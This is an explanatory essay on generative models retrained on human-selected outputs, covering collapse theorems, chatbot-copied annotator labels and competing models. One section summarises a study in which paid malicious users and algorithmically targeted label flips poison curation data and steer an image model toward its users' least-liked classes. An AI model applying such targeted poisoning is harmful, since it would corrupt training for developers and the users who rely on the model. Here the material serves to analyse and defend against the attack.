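Without selection, the loop only loses information. When people choose which outputs to keep, they add information in every round, so retraining can improve the model. But the model will also lose variety, even with unlimited data, because the kinds of output people like less make up a smaller share of each new dataset.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when models are retrained on outputs that people have selected. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. The researchers model a user's choice among K outputs as depending on each output's reward, using the same kind of formula that developers apply to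 preference labels. The next generative model then learns to reproduce the picks.

They proved that, if the first model's rewards have an upper limit, the average reward rises to the highest level that model could reach, while the variance of the reward falls to zero. Strictly, the theorem concerns e^r, which rises and falls with the reward r:

next average of e^r ≥ current average of e^r + ((K − 1) / K) × variance of e^r / highest e^r

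The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Users tend to pick outputs with higher rewards, so these make up a larger share of the picks than of everything the model produced.
2. The next model reproduces the picks, so its average reward is higher.
3. The gain is at least proportional to the variance. If all outputs had the same reward, users would have nothing to choose between and the average would stay put.
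4. The average can't pass the maximum, so the gains must eventually shrink to nothing. That can happen only if the variance does too.

Outputs that tie for the highest reward all survive, in their original proportions. Everything else fades away.

When developers mix real data into every round, the process stops short of this. The average reward still ends up higher than in the real data, and if the real share is large enough, the model provably stays close to the real data. This guarantee requires more than half real data when users choose between two outputs, and more than three-quarters when they choose among four.

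Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. An image classifier selected pictures in place of users. When the selection rule favoured airplanes, the model was producing little else within ten rounds. When the rule favoured pictures that the classifier could classify confidently, the mix of classes also became lopsided, although this rule was not based on any particular class. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward rose before levelling off.

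### A small preference, repeated

The process is easy to follow with two kinds of answer, A and B, and two answers per choice. Let p be the share of A among the model's answers, and w the probability that a person picks A when offered one of each. Both answers are A with probability p², and the pick is then certainly A. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and the person then picks A with probability w. So

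next share of A = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

If half the answers are A and half are B, and people pick A over B 60 percent of the time, retraining on the picked answers raises A's share from 50 to 55 percent, then to 60 and 65. It passes 90 percent in round 11 and 99 percent in round 22. B nearly disappears, even though 40 percent of people prefer it.

Rearranging the formula shows what drives the change:

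change in share = p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

The term p(1 − p) measures how mixed the answers are and corresponds to the variance in the theorem. The term 2w − 1 is the margin by which people prefer A to B. Any such margin moves A's share of the answers towards 100 percent, and its size affects only the speed. If people pick A 52 percent of the time, A needs about 55 rounds to reach 90 percent.

### When a chatbot makes some of the choices

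Now suppose that a fraction f of the choices are copied labels from a chatbot that picks A only 30 percent of the time. The combined probability of picking A is

(1 − f)w + 0.3f

A keeps gaining as long as this is above one half. With w at 60 percent, copying a fifth of the choices lowers it to 54 percent, so A still wins, but takes about 27 rounds to reach 90 percent instead of 11. Once f passes one third, the direction reverses and B takes over, although most people prefer A. The turning point depends on how clear people's preference is:

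| People who pick A | Copied share that reverses the direction |
|---|---|
| 51% | 4.8% |
| 52% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 90% | 67% |

Choices copied from the chatbot can most easily reverse the majority preference when people are almost evenly split. If people pick A 52 percent of the time, A is only 2 points above an even split, and every 10 percent of copied choices lowers A's share by 2.2 points. If people pick A 90 percent of the time, A is 40 points above an even split.

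In a single round, reversing a near-tie changes almost nothing. With w at 52 percent, A's share goes from 50 to 51 percent without copying, and to 49.9 percent if a tenth of the choices are copies. Over repeated rounds, A's share moves toward 100 percent in the first case and toward zero in the second, but only slowly. With a tenth of the choices copied, it would take roughly 550 rounds to fall to 10 percent, far more than any developer is likely to run. With 30 percent copied, it would take fewer than 25. The realistic danger is therefore a close question on which the chatbot has a strong preference and many annotators consult it.

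The reason for a near tie also matters. If nobody cares much whether an answer uses bullet points, little is lost when the chatbot's habit prevails. But a 52 percent majority could also come from two groups that disagree strongly, and then copied labels would settle the dispute without anyone having decided it.

The chatbot may instead exaggerate a preference that people already have. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, participants chose abstracts with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time. If a chatbot picked such abstracts 70 percent of the time and made a tenth of the choices, the combined figure would be about 54.2 percent, and the words would spread almost three-quarters faster. A chatbot related to the model in training might well have this stronger preference, since models tend to favor writing by related models.

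Mixing in real data makes the outcome less extreme. The table shows where A's share settles if people pick A 60 percent of the time, the chatbot picks it 30 percent of the time, and half of the real answers are A.

| Choices copied from the chatbot | No real data | 10% real data | 50% real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79% | 55% |
| 20% | 100% | 66% | 52% |
| 40% | 0% | 41% | 49% |

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves a general version of this contrast for users whose choices are noisy and varied. A small change in rewards can produce a completely different final model when there is no real data, but has only a limited effect when there is enough. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that enough real data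 also leads to a single stable outcome when the model gradually changes what people prefer.

But a stable model doesn't necessarily follow people's preferences. In the bottom row, real data keep A from disappearing but don't put it back in the lead. They pull the model towards what people wrote, which was half A, whereas preference labels that people make unaided would pull it towards what people prefer. A developer worried about copied labels needs more of these unaided labels.

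### Choices meant to mislead

People who copy a chatbot's answers are usually careless rather than hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a hostile case, in which a company pays people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform. Its equation for the mixture of honest and malicious users has the same form as the one above for copied labels.

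They found that the outcome depends on how the two groups' preferences relate across the model's current outputs. If outputs that honest users like tend to appeal to malicious users too, the average reward for honest users still rises to its maximum. If the preferences are negatively correlated, this is no longer guaranteed. The model may still improve when there are few malicious users, just as A kept gaining when a fifth of the choices were copied.

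To test this, the researchers retrained an image model on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten classes from airplanes (their favorite) to trucks (their least favorite). With unaltered preference labels, the model produced more and more airplanes. The researchers then flipped 20 percent of the labels. When they chose the labels at random, the model still produced a fair number of airplanes and cars, though results varied a lot between runs. When an algorithm chose the labels that would do the most damage, the model mainly produced images of the three lowest-ranked classes.

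Random flips, like the random errors discussed earlier, only shrink the majority's lead. An attacker who flips only A's wins can turn a 60 percent majority for A into a tie by changing 10 percent of all choices. Labels copied from a chatbot fall between the two, because their errors are consistent but not targeted.

Adding real data brought the model's mix of classes closer to the real one but did not move the model back toward what users wanted. An attack this strong requires a good estimate of what users like and control over which labels to flip. Annotators who copy have neither, so the 20 percent figure doesn't show how much copying a commercial project can tolerate.

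### Models that learn from one another

The theory so far assumes one model that learns only from itself, but an annotator for one company may paste in answers from another company's chatbot. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs, some of which people have selected. They proved that both models converge if each round includes enough real data and the training objectives are mathematically well behaved. The objectives of large neural networks generally aren't, though the models in their experiments converged anyway.

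More human selection brings a single model closer to what people want, but it can do the opposite when two models learn from each other's outputs. Suppose people care about accuracy and select answers that are one point more accurate, without noticing that these answers are also one point less detailed. The other model learns from them and passes 60 percent of the lost detail back in the next round. Over many rounds, the losses add up to 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 points of detail. If each point of lost detail lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, the total reduction is 1.5 points, so accuracy ends up half a point lower than before, even though people chose the more accurate answers.

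The researchers tested a more direct conflict with two image models. The simulated users of one preferred warm colours, and those of the other preferred cool ones. Half of each model's training data were real and half were selected outputs. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the 8,000 the warm model received in each round. This improved the warm model when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool one, but made it worse in a setting with a larger share.

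They also tested two copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, training one to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each learned only from the other's data. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but each improved by its own standard when given the other's kind of text. A developer who tested a model only on its intended task could therefore miss another model's influence on it.

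This arrangement resembles the AI industry more than a closed loop does, because chatbots from a few companies supply answers and labels to annotators everywhere. The experiments are much less realistic, because two models with opposite users and a fixed exchange of data are easier to push into conflict than models from several companies that mostly want similar things, such as correct and polite answers. Learning from another model is also not always harmful. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources.

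### More than one preference

Ferbach and colleagues' theorem assumes a single reward. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied selection that switches at random between two rewards, because users differ or because a developer wants, say, both accuracy and creativity. They proved that if one reward governs a share q of the choices and the other governs the rest, the model can keep producing the kinds of output that each reward favors, in proportions close to q and 1 − q.

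The result assumes that the two rewards favour clearly different outputs, that the original model produces some of each, and that outputs neither reward favours keep becoming rarer. If each reward also partly favours the outputs preferred under the other, the proportions can move away from q. With equal shares and a 10 percent overlap on the paper's scale, the first kind of output could settle anywhere between 44 and 56 percent.

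The proof also assumes that users choose from a very large number of outputs, which matters a great deal for preference labels. Suppose 60 percent of choices come from people who always prefer A and 40 percent from people who always prefer B. If they choose between two answers, A wins 60 percent of mixed pairs, as in the worked example, and eventually makes up all of the outputs. If they choose among four, people who prefer B are more likely to find one, and A's share settles at about 68 percent. It settles at 60 percent only when the number of answers is very large. In this example, B survives only if its supporters make more than 1/K of the choices, where K is the number of answers to choose from, so with pairs they must make more than half.

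The researchers' image experiment also shows that a minority preference can easily vanish. They retrained a CIFAR-10 model using two rewards, each favouring one class, and measured the variety of classes it produced. The table gives their measure as the number of equally common classes that would have the same variety.

| How selection worked | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| One preference | 1.0 |
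| Two preferences, split 30–70 | 1.0 |
| Two preferences, split 40–60 | 2.2 |
| Two preferences, split 50–50 | 3.0 |
| Five preferences, equal shares | 5.4 |

A preference that determined 30 percent of the choices had almost no lasting effect. Five equally strong preferences preserved much more variety, but only about half of the original ten classes remained. In a text experiment with GPT-2, a small, old language model, two rewards favoured answers of different lengths, and the model's answers stayed more varied when the target lengths were further apart.

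Falahati and colleagues compare their method to commercial training that balances helpfulness against harmlessness. The comparison holds best where a developer keeps separate rewards and alternates between them. If a developer instead pools everyone's labels to train one reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, that model's single score favors the majority, and the minority loses its separate influence. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), a model's owner and the public select outputs in turn, and even well-meant attempts to combine their preferences can reduce diversity or give an advantage to whoever selects first.

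### From selected outputs to commercial training

In all of these selection experiments, formulas or classifiers made the choices instead of people, and the models were tiny by current standards. The theorems usually assume that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. Real annotators also judge answers to thousands of different prompts, so they may favor a trait on one prompt and reject it on another. Developers can also change the annotators' instructions when they notice an unwanted trait.

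The mathematics is still close to that of preference training. Ferbach and colleagues showed that when users choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with a penalty strength β of 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1. In theory, a single training run at that strength would take A from 50 to 98 percent if people pick it 60 percent of the time. If copied labels lowered that 60 percent to 48, A would end at 31 percent. As with the overused words, one training run can be enough to magnify a small bias in the labels.

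Whether the tilt keeps growing after that depends on which model each round of training starts from. If developers continue from the previous model, the effects of successive rounds multiply, as in the worked example. If they return to the same base model each time, the penalty pulls every new model towards that base model. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses this second approach, retraining one base model on all the checked data collected so far. Copied labels would still tilt each new model, but the tilt would stay the same size unless annotators copied more, or their own preferences or the chatbot they copied from changed.
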